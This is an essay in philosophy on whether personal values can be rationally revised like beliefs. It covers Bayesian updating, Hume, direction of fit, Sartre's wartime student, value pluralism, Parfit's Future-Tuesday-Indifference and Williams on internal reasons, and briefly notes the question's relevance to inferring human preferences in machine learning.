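# Can personal values be rationally revised as beliefs are? The value–belief distinction and what it means for learning human preferences

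## Values, beliefs and what it means to revise them rationally

People change both their beliefs and what they care about. It is widely accepted that a good change of belief follows the evidence. Philosophers have long disputed whether any comparable standard applies to changes in values. This dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what value judgements are and whether anything could make them correct. Some philosophers hold that a person can discover that she has been caring about the wrong things. Others hold that reasoning can only show her how to get what she already cares about. Still others hold that a value is a way of living, which it makes no sense to test. The dispute also matters in machine learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do and have to decide how much of an action to attribute to each of belief, value and error.

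A personal value here is something a person cares about in a lasting way. It differs from a preference, which only ranks one option above another. Someone may prefer the train to the bus because she loves trains, or because she believes the bus is late.

### Two changes of mind

*Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting in which the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson argue about whether people can doubt their values, includes everyday examples of how a belief and a value can change. Callard is about 80% confident that it is not snowing outside, and would change her mind if she went out and found snow. Her values changed with respect to books. In high school she bought and collected them, and she thinks she sincerely valued them as physical objects. During college she realised that what she liked was the ideas inside. Now she throws a book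 out after reading it, and buys another copy if she wants to read it again.

In both cases, Callard ends up with a different attitude and can tell a sensible story about how she got there. But the snow determines whether her new belief is better than her old one, and it is hard to say what determines whether her new attitude to the books is better. A man who still collects first editions may be missing nothing, and even if he is, nobody could correct him by having him look, as they could if he were wrong about the snow.

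Rational revision means changing an attitude because of considerations that count for or against it. A change of belief caused by a blow to the head or a pill doesn't qualify. Hanson points out that people can also cause such changes on purpose, for example by choosing films or friends they know will shift their values. Callard replies that this is doing something that will result in a change of values, much like choosing to take the pill. She seems right about this much, at least. Low rent can be an excellent reason to move in with opera lovers, and living with them may lead someone to love opera, but the low rent doesn't count in favour of opera itself.

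### How evidence changes a belief

The standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. It works on credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Callard's credence that it is not snowing is 0.8, so her credence that it is snowing is 0.2. Suppose a colleague now walks in with white flakes on her coat. If it is snowing, the chance of seeing this is high, say 0.9. If it isn't, the chance is perhaps 0.05, since there might be plaster dust in the stairwell. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting credence by the chance of the evidence on that possibility, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

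P(snow, given flakes) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

Her credence that it is not snowing has dropped from 0.80 to 0.18. A second person who started with a credence of 0.5 in snow would reach about 0.95 on the same evidence. The two would start 30 percentage points apart and end 13 apart, and more evidence of the same sort would bring them closer.

The calculation needs a hypothesis that is either true or false, and evidence that is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If Callard notices that her full shelves bore her, she has good evidence about herself and can lower her probability that she cares about books, exactly as she updated on the flakes. It is disputed whether her boredom is also evidence about what is *worth* caring about.

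Callard thinks the method does not carry over to values, because to doubt something is to ask whether it is true, and a value is not simply true or false. Hanson replies that people don't test all their beliefs at once either. They question one belief while holding others fixed, and they can do the same with values by checking whether their choices are consistent or by looking harder at where a value leads. He gives the example of his own libertarianism, which used to be stronger. He came to care more about whether a culture can last, noticed that the cultures that had lasted were not very libertarian, and so cared less about libertarianism.

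That looks like a change made for reasons, but it depended entirely on another value, the one about lasting cultures, which did not change. Callard objects that a conflict between two values doesn't tell a person which one should give way. If she loves buying dresses and also wants room to move in her bedroom, she can see that the two conflict, but she still has to decide which matters more. Hanson is right that holding something fixed is not a defect peculiar to thinking about values. But beliefs and values still differ, as his own opening list of tools shows. He names consistency with one another and with evidence for beliefs, but begins with consistency alone for values.

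### The parts of valuing

Whether values can be rationally revised as beliefs are depends largely on what valuing involves. Callard describes a view, which she thinks correct but does not claim as her own, that valuing something takes three dispositions. The person tends to believe that the thing is valuable. She has desires directed at it, such as wanting to take part. And she is disposed to feel loss if it goes, and anger or betrayal if someone damages it. Callard uses square dancing as an example of having one of these without the others. She believes that it is valuable and is glad it exists, but has no interest in doing it.

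It is not irrational to believe something valuable without valuing it. As Kubala (2017) remarks in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, people have limited time and feeling to invest but can judge any number of things to be good. He then argues for the more surprising converse, that a person can value something without believing it valuable. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless because athletes earn too much for what they contribute, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators waste their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the players. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and he considers his frustration perfectly fitting. He still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit.

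Kubala accepts that Rafael may value the buzz of the tournament, which he could well believe to be good, rather than football itself. The proposed test is whether he still follows football after the tournament ends. Kubala also rejects the objection that Rafael must have a hidden belief that football is valuable, because the only grounds for attributing that belief to him are the feelings and motives it was supposed to accompany. A defender of the three-part view could reserve the word "valuing" for cases where all three parts are present, which would make part of the disagreement about a word. Even then, the belief and the other parts can exist without each other, so an argument that changes what someone *judges* to be valuable may not change what she cares about.

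### Final and derived values

Some changes of value are easy to explain because the value depended on a belief. The classic example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but those reasons also come to an end. Hume argues that such a chain cannot go on forever, so something must be desirable for its own sake.

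This man values health and exercise because he believes they lead to something else he values, so for him they are derived values. Freedom from pain is a final value, which he holds for its own sake.

Derived values respond to evidence through the beliefs that support them. If the man learned that his exercises were ruining his joints and doing nothing for his health, he would have reason to stop without changing his mind about what ultimately matters. Hume gives a simpler case in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his earlier *Treatise*. I may long for a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, he writes, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." Hume is a little optimistic here, since people often keep up a habit after it stops serving its purpose. Still, a person who does so for no further purpose has either failed to adjust or come to value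 the activity for itself.

All sides in the dispute can accept this. They disagree about final values, which don't rest on a belief that one thing leads to another, so there is no such belief to correct. It can be hard to tell whether a value is final or derived. Callard says that she can only describe losing her attachment to books as discovering that she really valued the ideas in them. She may have misread herself, and the books were a derived value from the start. Or she may once have valued them for their own sake and then stopped, in which case a final value did change.

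### Hume on reason and ends

Hume thought that reasoning cannot criticise a final value at all. He allowed that people can call a passion (his word covers both desires and emotions) unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false supposition, like the longing for the bad fruit, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. If there is no such mistake, the passion is not contrary to reason. In Hume's notorious example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Hume said the same of someone who prefers what he admits is the lesser good for himself over the greater.

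Hume was not recommending these preferences and could condemn them, but he thought it was a mistake to call them "contrary to reason." He argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that something can be true or false only if it represents things as being a certain way. Passions, including desires, represent nothing, in his view. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, is a fact about a person that can't be accurate or inaccurate. He concluded that no passion can conflict with reason. The obvious premise to challenge is that desires represent nothing.

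Hume makes a separate point about inference in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He observes that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case and then move without warning to statements about what ought to be. He asks how the second sort could follow from the first, since "ought" introduces a new relation. Nobody can deduce "you ought to run" from "running prolongs life" without a further premise, such as that you ought to do what prolongs your life. This gap between "is" and "ought" explains why the Bayesian calculation stalled over the books. An observation about shelves and boredom bears on what is worth caring about only if something links the two, and that link is already a claim about value. The gap does not by itself show that statements about what ought to be are never true.

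### Direction of fit

Many later philosophers have tried to capture Hume's contrast between belief and desire with the idea of direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in 1957. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. On this picture, beliefs are like the detective's record and should change to match the world, while desires are like the shopping list, and the world is supposed to change to match them. If values belong with desires, then a mismatch between the world and a value is no reason to give the value up.

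The direction-of-fit picture is attractive but surprisingly hard to turn into a definition. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) examines Michael Smith's attempt. Roughly, he proposes that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so, whereas a desire tends to persist and move her to bring the thing about. If "perception" means that the person comes to *believe* that the thing is not so, the definition is circular, because it uses belief to explain what belief is. If it means only that things *appear* otherwise, the definition gives wrong answers. For example, a driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but never stops believing that the road is dry.

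Smith's test has trouble with other cases too. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and stays sure while conceding that the black clouds make it look as though it will. By Smith's test, his belief begins to look like a wish. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops whenever they start to lose. By the same test, her desire looks like a belief, although she does want them to win while she supports them.

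One could instead claim that beliefs ought to fit the world and desires need not. Sobel and Copp reply that this assumes the very difference that needed explaining, which is that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied. They conclude that direction of fit may be only a metaphor.

They still think belief and desire differ in many of the roles they play in a person's thinking, and they accept that norms of evidence govern belief while norms of practical reason govern desire. But their objection means that nobody can prove values are beyond the reach of evidence by pointing to direction of fit, if sorting attitudes by direction of fit already requires knowing which of them are beliefs.

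### Three separate questions

Cognitivism is the view that value judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists deny this. On a typical non-cognitivist account, someone who calls lying wrong is expressing disapproval or issuing a prescription, not describing anything. In a 2020 survey of philosophers (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), about 69% of the 1,636 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards cognitivism about moral judgement, and about 21% accepted or leaned towards non-cognitivism. The question covered only moral judgement, so a philosopher could count "lying is wrong" as a belief and still think that a love of books is not one.

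The two labels also conflate the questions of whether values are beliefs, whether they can be true, and whether reasons can count for or against them.

The three-part account gives a mixed answer to whether values are beliefs, since a tendency to believe is only one part of valuing. The philosopher Alex Gregory goes further in his 2021 book *Desire as Belief*, arguing that desires are just beliefs with a particular normative content. David Lewis had earlier attacked one form of this idea with a mathematical proof. If Gregory is right, the contrast between the two lists is misleading, and desires ought to respond to evidence as other beliefs do. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) objects that Gregory overestimates how much desires respond to evidence, and prefers the view that a desire involves something like a perceptual appearance of value.

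Whether values can be true is a separate question from whether they are beliefs, because an attitude might be accurate or inaccurate without being a belief, as a visual appearance is. Allan Hazlett defends the claim that desires have accuracy conditions in a 2024 book, which Gregory (2026) reviews warmly in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*. Even attitudes that can be true might all be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, error theorists can agree with other cognitivists that moral judgements are beliefs but hold that all of them are false. On that view, a person who followed the evidence perfectly would end up with no moral beliefs of the kind worth having.

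Whether values can be rationally revised depends most directly on whether reasons can count for or against them. The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions. Yet he thought that reasoning constrains them tightly, because anyone who calls an action wrong is committed to calling every relevantly similar action wrong, whoever does it. Values can therefore be open to argument even if they do not describe anything. Argument may be more limited in that case, though, because someone who condemns one action and excuses another just like it can restore consistency equally well by dropping either judgement.

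## Sartre's student: choosing between two ways of living

Consistency gives even less guidance to someone who holds two values that do not contradict each other but who cannot act on both. The best-known case comes from *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), based on a public lecture that the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre gave in Paris in October 1945. Sartre recalls a student who came to him for advice during the war.

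The student longed to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was on bad terms with his mother and inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He could go to England and fight with the Free French Forces, or he could stay and help her to live. He knew that she would despair if he left.

Whatever the student did for his mother was sure to help her. If he set out for England, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way, or arrive and spend the war filling in forms. But his mother was only one person, and the war concerned a whole nation. Sartre adds that the student was torn between two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and another wider in scope but more open to dispute.

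Part of the student's choice depends on ordinary beliefs. He could ask how many volunteers got through Spain, and might raise his credence that he would reach a fighting unit from 0.4 to 0.8, which could well affect his decision. But even if he knew exactly what would happen either way, he would still have to decide how much his mother's despair mattered compared with the fight.

Sartre considers where the student might look for an answer. A Christian should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it isn't clear which road is harder, or whether the student owes more love to his mother or to his fellow patriots. Kant held that people should treat others as ends and never merely as means. If the student stays, he risks treating the people who fight on his behalf as means, and if he goes, he risks treating his mother that way.

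The student proposed to follow his feelings, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replies that the student can only find out how strong his love is from what he does. Once he has stayed, he can truthfully say that he loved her enough to stay, but by then he has already chosen. This seems overstated, because people often have good evidence of how much they love someone before a crisis, from years of smaller sacrifices. Still, even if the student knew exactly how strong his feelings were, that would not settle whether he *ought* to follow the stronger one.

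He could not hand the decision to an adviser either. Some priests supported the Resistance, some collaborated and some were waiting to see, so anyone who picked a priest would know roughly what advice to expect. The student also knew what he would hear from Sartre, who told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

Sartre denies that this makes the choice a whim. The student can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing would also be a choice, and he is fully responsible for the result. Sartre compares him to a painter. We can't say in advance what a painter ought to paint, and we don't blame him for not following rules set beforehand.

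### The argument that values are ways of living

The lecture suggests more generally that a value is a way of living, which a person can take up or drop but cannot test. Joe Edelman, who writes about designing technology and institutions around what people value, gives a helpful account of what such a way of living might be. For him, a value is how a person goes about things in a certain context. He distinguishes values from goals, which are outcomes a person wants, and from plans, which are particular actions a person intends to take.

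One of his examples is a cyclist who usually rides lost in thought. One day she tries attending to the wind and how it feels on her skin. She likes this and decides to ride this way because it seems a better way to ride, not for any payoff. In another example, a man tries being honest with a friend to get something off his chest. He finds that honesty feels good and that the friendship becomes closer to the kind he believes in. Eventually he tries to be honest with his friends without using honesty to achieve anything else, so it has turned from a derived value into a final one. When they talk, he notices moments that call for honesty and acts on them, without following a script.

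Neither Sartre nor Edelman puts forward the following argument, but their examples help to make it convincing:

1. To revise an attitude rationally is to test whether it is true.
2. A value is a manner of acting and attending. It makes no claim about the world, so it can't be true or false.
3. Someone could judge a value by another standard instead, such as whether it makes people happy. But any standard for judging ways of living is itself a value.
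4. So there is no neutral test for values, and nobody can revise them rationally as people revise beliefs.

The argument is strong. Riding attentively is no more true or false than a swimming stroke is. A friend might still complain that the cyclist now takes twice as long to get to work, but his complaint assumes that speed matters more than the feel of the wind, and she may not agree. If he defends speed by saying that it leaves more time for her family, he is appealing to another value, family. He could keep giving reasons without ever reaching a standard that isn't also a value.

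### Doubt, probability and remorse

In *Changes of Mind*, the philosopher Gustavo Ortiz-Millán (2006) compares how people change their minds about facts and about values to defend the claim that value judgements are not true or false. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of inquiry. In his factual example, Chris works for the CIA and believes that his subordinate Derek is innocent of spying for the other side. Chris has also committed himself to accepting the findings of a report, and the report incriminates Derek. He now has two contradictory beliefs, and one of them must be false. He should suspend judgement and investigate. In the meantime he can assign a probability to each possibility, perhaps 0.7 to guilt and 0.3 to innocence. When he finds out the truth, he drops the false belief.

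Ortiz-Millán argues that Sartre's student can be in doubt about which option has the better justification, but not about which judgement is true. If value judgements were beliefs, the student would have to proceed as Chris does, treating "I ought to stay" and "I ought to go" as rival hypotheses, estimating the probability of each, and discarding whichever turned out false. But the student may find a compromise that was not among the original options, such as joining a resistance group near home, whereas Chris can't discover that Derek is something between innocent and guilty. And if the student leaves, his obligation to his mother still stands and it would be appropriate for him to feel remorse, which nobody need feel about rejecting a false belief.

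The point about probability is the weakest part of this argument. Ortiz-Millán says the student can't assign probabilities to his options because value judgements are not true or false, but this assumes what the comparison was meant to establish. People do say things like "I'm fairly sure it would be wrong to lie to her, but I could be mistaken", and some philosophers have worked out detailed theories of how to act when unsure which moral view is correct. Such talk may express only how strongly someone feels, but that needs an argument.

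Ortiz-Millán also presents a more technical argument from Levi. Suppose that judging one option better than another is the same as being certain that it is objectively better, and that *not* judging it better is the same as being certain that it isn't. A person would then be certain one way or the other about every pair of options, and could never suspend judgement. Since people can suspend their beliefs, value judgements would not be beliefs. A cognitivist should reject the second supposition, because a student who has not yet concluded that going is better need not be certain that it isn't.

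The student's remorse can be explained without denying that value judgements are true or false, and Ortiz-Millán notes that Levi himself doubts whether remorse is inevitable. A woman who owes money to two people but can repay only one may be right to repay the first, but she still owes the second, and her belief that she does is still true. Similarly, it may be true that both the student's mother and his country have a claim on him. If he decides that he should go, all things considered, he gives up at most the belief that he should stay, all things considered. He can still believe that his mother had a claim on him.

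### Taylor on what the student did not choose

In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor used these prior claims to argue against the idea of radical choice, a choice that creates a person's values instead of resting on them. In his view, the student faces a dilemma only because his mother and the fight already have claims on him. If the student had created those claims by choosing, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them void, and he could give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream, but he plainly cannot do either.

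The details of the case support Taylor. Sartre's student never considers siding with his father, or leaving both his mother and the war for a quiet life elsewhere. By the time the student asks for advice, he has only two serious options, and he didn't need to invent a value to rule out the others.

Taylor also asks what it would be like to choose radically between the two demands. If the student weighs them and finds one weightier, he is making a judgement, so the choice isn't radical. If he picks one without weighing them, it is hard to see how he has settled a moral question.

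Taylor's objection is strong against Sartre's more extreme remarks, such as that an option has value only because someone chooses it. It is weaker against the argument that values can't be tested. The student may be unable to cancel his mother's claim on him because he grew up loving her, but that wouldn't make the claim correct. People can't cancel a fear of heights at will either. Taylor shows that the student starts with values he did not choose, but it would take a further argument to show that they are the right ones.

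Taylor also thought that people can revise such values by describing more truthfully what they care about, because a better description can change the caring itself. Suppose the student has been describing his wish to fight as patriotism, and comes to admit that it is mostly a wish for revenge. He may then care about it less, even though he has not learned anything about Spain or the Free French, and he has not just picked a side. But whether revenge is a worse motive than patriotism is another question about values.

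### Attitudes that can be unreasonable without being false

Ortiz-Millán's view provides a more direct objection to the claim that rational revision always tests for truth. He denies that value judgements are true or false, but still thinks that a conflict between values should lead us to look for the better reasons. He criticises the British philosopher Bernard Williams for being too relaxed about inconsistent value judgements. If Ortiz-Millán is right, the student can choose well or badly even though no truth about values settles the choice.

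Intentions are an example of how this could work. An intention to swim the Channel tomorrow is not true or false, but it is unreasonable for someone who can barely swim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon groups such attitudes with beliefs and calls them "judgment-sensitive". Copp and Sobel, two critics of direction of fit, set out his definition in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (2002). An ideally rational person would have such an attitude whenever she judged that there were sufficient reasons for it, and would lose it when she judged that reasons of the appropriate kind did not support it. Scanlon also counts fear and admiration among these attitudes. Hunger is not one of them, because a person who still feels hungry after a large meal is not being irrational.

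The phrase "of the appropriate kind" excludes bribes. An offer of money is not the appropriate kind of reason to admire a tyrant, just as low rent was not the appropriate kind of reason to love opera.

Hume could accept that a fear is unreasonable if it rests on a false belief. But a man may know that the spider in his bath is harmless and be terrified anyway. Most people, probably including him, would still say that his fear is unreasonable. So an attitude can be open to rational criticism without being a belief or resting on a false one, and the first step of the argument looks wrong.

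Copp and Sobel complain that Scanlon leaves it unclear what kind of fact this is. He writes that sensitivity to judgements about reasons is part of what makes such an attitude what it is. He might mean that belief and intention are partly defined by how they *ought* to respond to reasons, in which case everyday explanations of what people do are not purely empirical. Or he might mean, less radically, that they are ordinary psychological states that do respond to reasons in rational people. Copp and Sobel also think the first reading may be circular. If a belief is by definition something that ought to follow a person's beliefs about evidence, then those beliefs ought to follow still others, and so on, which leaves belief undefined.

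A different limitation, more important for values, is that Scanlon's definition ties a person's attitudes to what *she* judges to be a good reason. A woman who judged cruelty to be a good reason for admiring someone, and who admired cruel people, would pass the test. Criticising her requires the value judgement that cruelty is not a good reason for admiration.

### Criticising values by means of other values

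Some non-cognitivists accept this but deny that it puts values beyond criticism. Allan Gibbard argues in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call an attitude rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Someone who calls the fear of the spider unreasonable is expressing acceptance of norms that rule out being terrified of harmless things, rather than reporting an extra fact about the fear.

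The British philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that people have attitudes towards their own attitudes. They can be ashamed of their impatience, or admire someone kinder than they are. They can also worry that they would drop some value if they were better informed or more sympathetic. For Blackburn, that worry is roughly what it means to think that one's values might be mistaken. He thinks people are entitled to call value judgements true or false in this sense, even though they begin as attitudes rather than descriptions.

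Edelman's list of ways someone might value treating people includes "without mercy", next to honestly and generously. A manager who prides herself on her lack of mercy might become ashamed of it when she sees a junior colleague in tears. She judges her mercilessness by another value, kindness, so the test isn't neutral. But her change isn't arbitrary, because she already cared about kindness and noticed something that kindness made important. People question their beliefs piecemeal too, as Hanson pointed out.

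The hard case is a manager who feels no shame and whose other values all support being merciless. Blackburn and Gibbard can sincerely condemn her, but they have no argument that must persuade her given what she cares about. The same goes for anyone whose preferences are strange but perfectly coherent. I don't think this is a defect of non-cognitivism in particular, as critics often claim, because a philosopher who tells the manager that she is overlooking a moral fact is unlikely to persuade her either. The case does show that the argument's conclusion conflates two claims. It is plausible that no test of values would convince everyone regardless of what they already value, but much less plausible that nothing ever counts for or against a value.

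### When there is more than one good answer

One can think that reasons bear on values and still agree with Sartre that reasons don't settle the student's choice. Joseph Raz, a value pluralist, holds in *The Practice of Value* (2001) that there are many distinct values, not different forms of a single supreme one, and that no life can realise all of them. There are therefore many decent and worthwhile ways to live that exclude one another.

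Raz argues that two lives can both be good even though what makes one good may be exactly what the other lacks. He gives an example from architecture. The features that make a church an outstanding Byzantine church would make it a bad Gothic one, but people can admire one church of each kind without contradiction. They judge each by the standards of its own kind, and if it does well by those standards they can call it good without qualification. He says the same about systems of criminal justice that work on different principles. One could extend this to the student, who might become an admirable son or an admirable soldier. Being constantly at home is part of being such a son and incompatible with being such a soldier.

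A kind also has to be worth belonging to, since a highly skilled torturer is not good without qualification. Raz thinks that many values, such as the excellence of an opera or a close friendship, could not exist unless people had at some point developed the practices that sustain them. But he denies that a practice makes something good just because people follow it. People have to argue about whether it is good, using all the concepts and information they have. Raz accepts that they can explain values only in terms of other values, but he doesn't think this makes the argument pointless, and he seems to be right. The friend who defended a faster ride to work by appealing to the cyclist's family may not have been neutral, but he gave her something to consider.

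Raz remarks that works of different kinds are often of incommensurate value. Neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. Philosophers often support this idea with a small improvement to one of the options. Suppose the student can't rank staying (S) and going (G), and then learns of a boat that would spare him the Spanish camp. Going by boat (G⁺) is better than going through Spain. If staying and going had been exactly equal, this would settle the matter:

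If S = G and G⁺ > G, then G⁺ > S.

Yet the student could reasonably still be torn, which suggests that the options were not equal. A sceptic can reply that one option was better all along and the student doesn't know which. A small improvement would not remove that uncertainty either.

Claire Kirwin's *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (2023) explains differences in what people value in another way. Kirwin is a realist, so she thinks people discover value in the world rather than create it by caring. She argues that one person can love vanilla ice cream and another peanut-butter-cup without either being mistaken, although realism seems to imply otherwise. Her reason is that people have different kinds of expertise in noticing value. In her example, a janitor entering a professor's study notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices rare orchids, and a detective notices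 signs of a possible crime. Everything they notice is there. In her view, someone who dislikes ice cream is missing something, as a colour-blind person is, but is neither mistaken nor to blame.

This matters for the claim that a value is a manner of attending and so can't be right or wrong, because attention can reveal things or miss them. The cyclist who attends to the wind has noticed something about riding that she used to overlook, and Edelman himself describes her as having *learned* a value. Kirwin says that when she came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, it felt as though they had always had a depth she had been unable to see. She answers the suspicion that people just favor their current tastes with an example of a change for the worse. She used to enjoy difficult foreign films and now prefers crime series, which she regards as the loss of an ability.

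Kirwin grants that other views can account for such experiences, and she does not treat them as proof of realism. She aims to show that realism is compatible with people differing in what they value. She also thinks that some comparisons have a correct answer, and that a person may be wrong to put personal loyalty before justice in a particular situation. Her view therefore leaves open that the student could see clearly what is good about staying and about fighting, and still misjudge which should come first.

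Ruth Chang, in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, gives choice a larger role. She rejects the assumption that if two options are comparable, one must be better, worse or equal to the other. In her view they can also be "on a par". She also doubts that anything is better than anything else without qualification. "You are better than me" is incomplete until the speaker says in what respect, such as spelling or moral conduct. If the student asks which option is better, he also has to say in what respect, and the answer for being a good son would differ from the answer for helping to defeat Germany.

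Chang then claims that people can create reasons as well as discover them. Elsewhere she has argued that they do this by committing themselves when the reasons they have discovered do not settle a choice. If the student commits himself to his mother, he gives himself a new reason to stay. This is close to what Sartre told him, except that for Chang the reasons he discovers come first. They can rule out collaborating with the occupiers, and no commitment could make that reasonable.

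Taylor's objection applies here too, though with less force. If the student can create a reason by committing himself, it seems he could also remove it by withdrawing the commitment, perhaps as soon as he finds life at home dull. His mother may have come to rely on him by then, but her reliance is an ordinary reason, which he discovers rather than creates. Chang needs to explain how a commitment he was free to make can bind him before anyone else depends on it.

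## The man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays

Sartre's student had to choose between two worthwhile things, whereas the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who prefers something with nothing in its favour. Parfit used the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue, against Hume, that a final preference can be irrational in itself.

The man cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and he cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he is indifferent to pain or pleasure on any future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

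Parfit removes every false belief that might explain the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, and he agrees that he himself will be the one in pain. He knows that Tuesdays are just part of a conventional calendar. He also has none of the usual reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, such as wanting to do penance or toughen himself. On Hume's view, his preference is therefore neither rational nor irrational, just like the one about the scratched finger.

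Parfit disagrees because he thinks our reasons usually come from what we desire, and seldom from the desire itself. A woman's reason for reading a book, for example, is usually something about the book, such as its wit, and seldom that she wants to read it. If nothing about a thing makes it worth wanting, the desire for it is open to rational criticism, which is all Parfit means by calling the desire irrational. The man can only say that he prefers the agony because it will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit says "is no reason."

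Parfit's criticism is about how someone ranks pains, given how much they dislike each one at the time. He does not extend it to every odd preference. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the squeak of chalk although they don't mind very similar squeaks. Parfit thinks none of these likes and dislikes can be irrational. He even defends a desire that there should be parsley on the moon, a whim made up by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

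Parfit compares the case with attitudes closer to ordinary ones, because some readers may think it too bizarre to be worth discussing. Many people care more about pain in the near future than about pain further off. Parfit imagines a man with a cruder version of this bias, who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit also imagines a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but cares little about those a quarter of a mile further out. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says that indifference to future Tuesdays is like the common bias towards the near, only "more obviously arbitrary."

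### Filling in the details

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that he seems much less irrational once we imagine him in detail as a fully coherent person. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell, who disagrees, describes the two ways she imagines him.

On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is glad to have booked the painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he is horrified. Street points out that he then works against himself. On Monday he might hide the anaesthetic, and on Tuesday he would search the house for it. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week, so our objection may really be a moral one, that he is making another person suffer against that person's will. Parfit's description fits this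 reading best, because he says the man cares about his pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes.

On the other reading, the man's preferences never change, so he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he is having it. Street calls this man Indy. He feels the pain but stays calm, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of walking on hot coals. His choice to book the operation for a Tuesday no longer seems mad, because he won't suffer from it in the ordinary way that day.

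Chappell objects that this changes the case. Indy becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays whether or not he knows the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So he may just prefer to have his pains when they will bother him least, as most people would.

Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and he discounts Tuesdays just because they are Tuesdays. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain will be as agonising as ever. Suppose a machine can give him any experience, including the belief that it is Wednesday. He can choose intense suffering on Tuesday, while falsely believing it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses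 Tuesday, Chappell thinks, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

The dilemma shows that Street's defence relied heavily on Indy's calm. It doesn't show that she is wrong about the man who chooses Tuesday, because she could accept that his choice is very strange and still deny that he has made a mistake.

### Reasons that depend on a person's own values

Behind this is Street's general theory, constructivism, which she defends in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010). On her account, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from his existing values together with the facts. People can get this wrong if they are mistaken about the facts, but nothing outside a person's values could make them correct. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that valuing anything at all commits a person to certain moral values. Street thinks no particular values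 follow from valuing alone. In a line quoted by the philosopher Kenneth Walden, she writes that the content of a person's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points." On this view, if a man can knowingly and coherently remain indifferent to Tuesday's pain, he has no reason to avoid it.

The man may not be coherent, however. In an earlier post, *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), Chappell argues that the preference is irrational because it fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would include avoiding pain on future Tuesdays. If so, he might fail Street's own standard. But the man's critics have to show that the day doesn't matter, because otherwise pains on different days aren't alike in every relevant way. Hare's demand for consistency has the same gap, since it doesn't specify which similarities are relevant.

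### Petrol, gin and the army

Bernard Williams had defended a related view of reasons in 1979, in *Internal and external reasons*. He describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If the man mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain his action. But Williams says that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does.

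An internal reason is one that a person could reach by sound deliberation from motives he already has. The man's desire for gin gives him no internal reason to drink the petrol, because sound deliberation would not rest on his false belief that it is gin. Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, along with simple desires. He also includes imagination in deliberation. Someone may look forward to a change until he imagines concretely what it would be like, and then stop wanting it. Imagination can also give him new desires. Williams thinks there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or even conversion, so on his view many changes in what people value can be rational.

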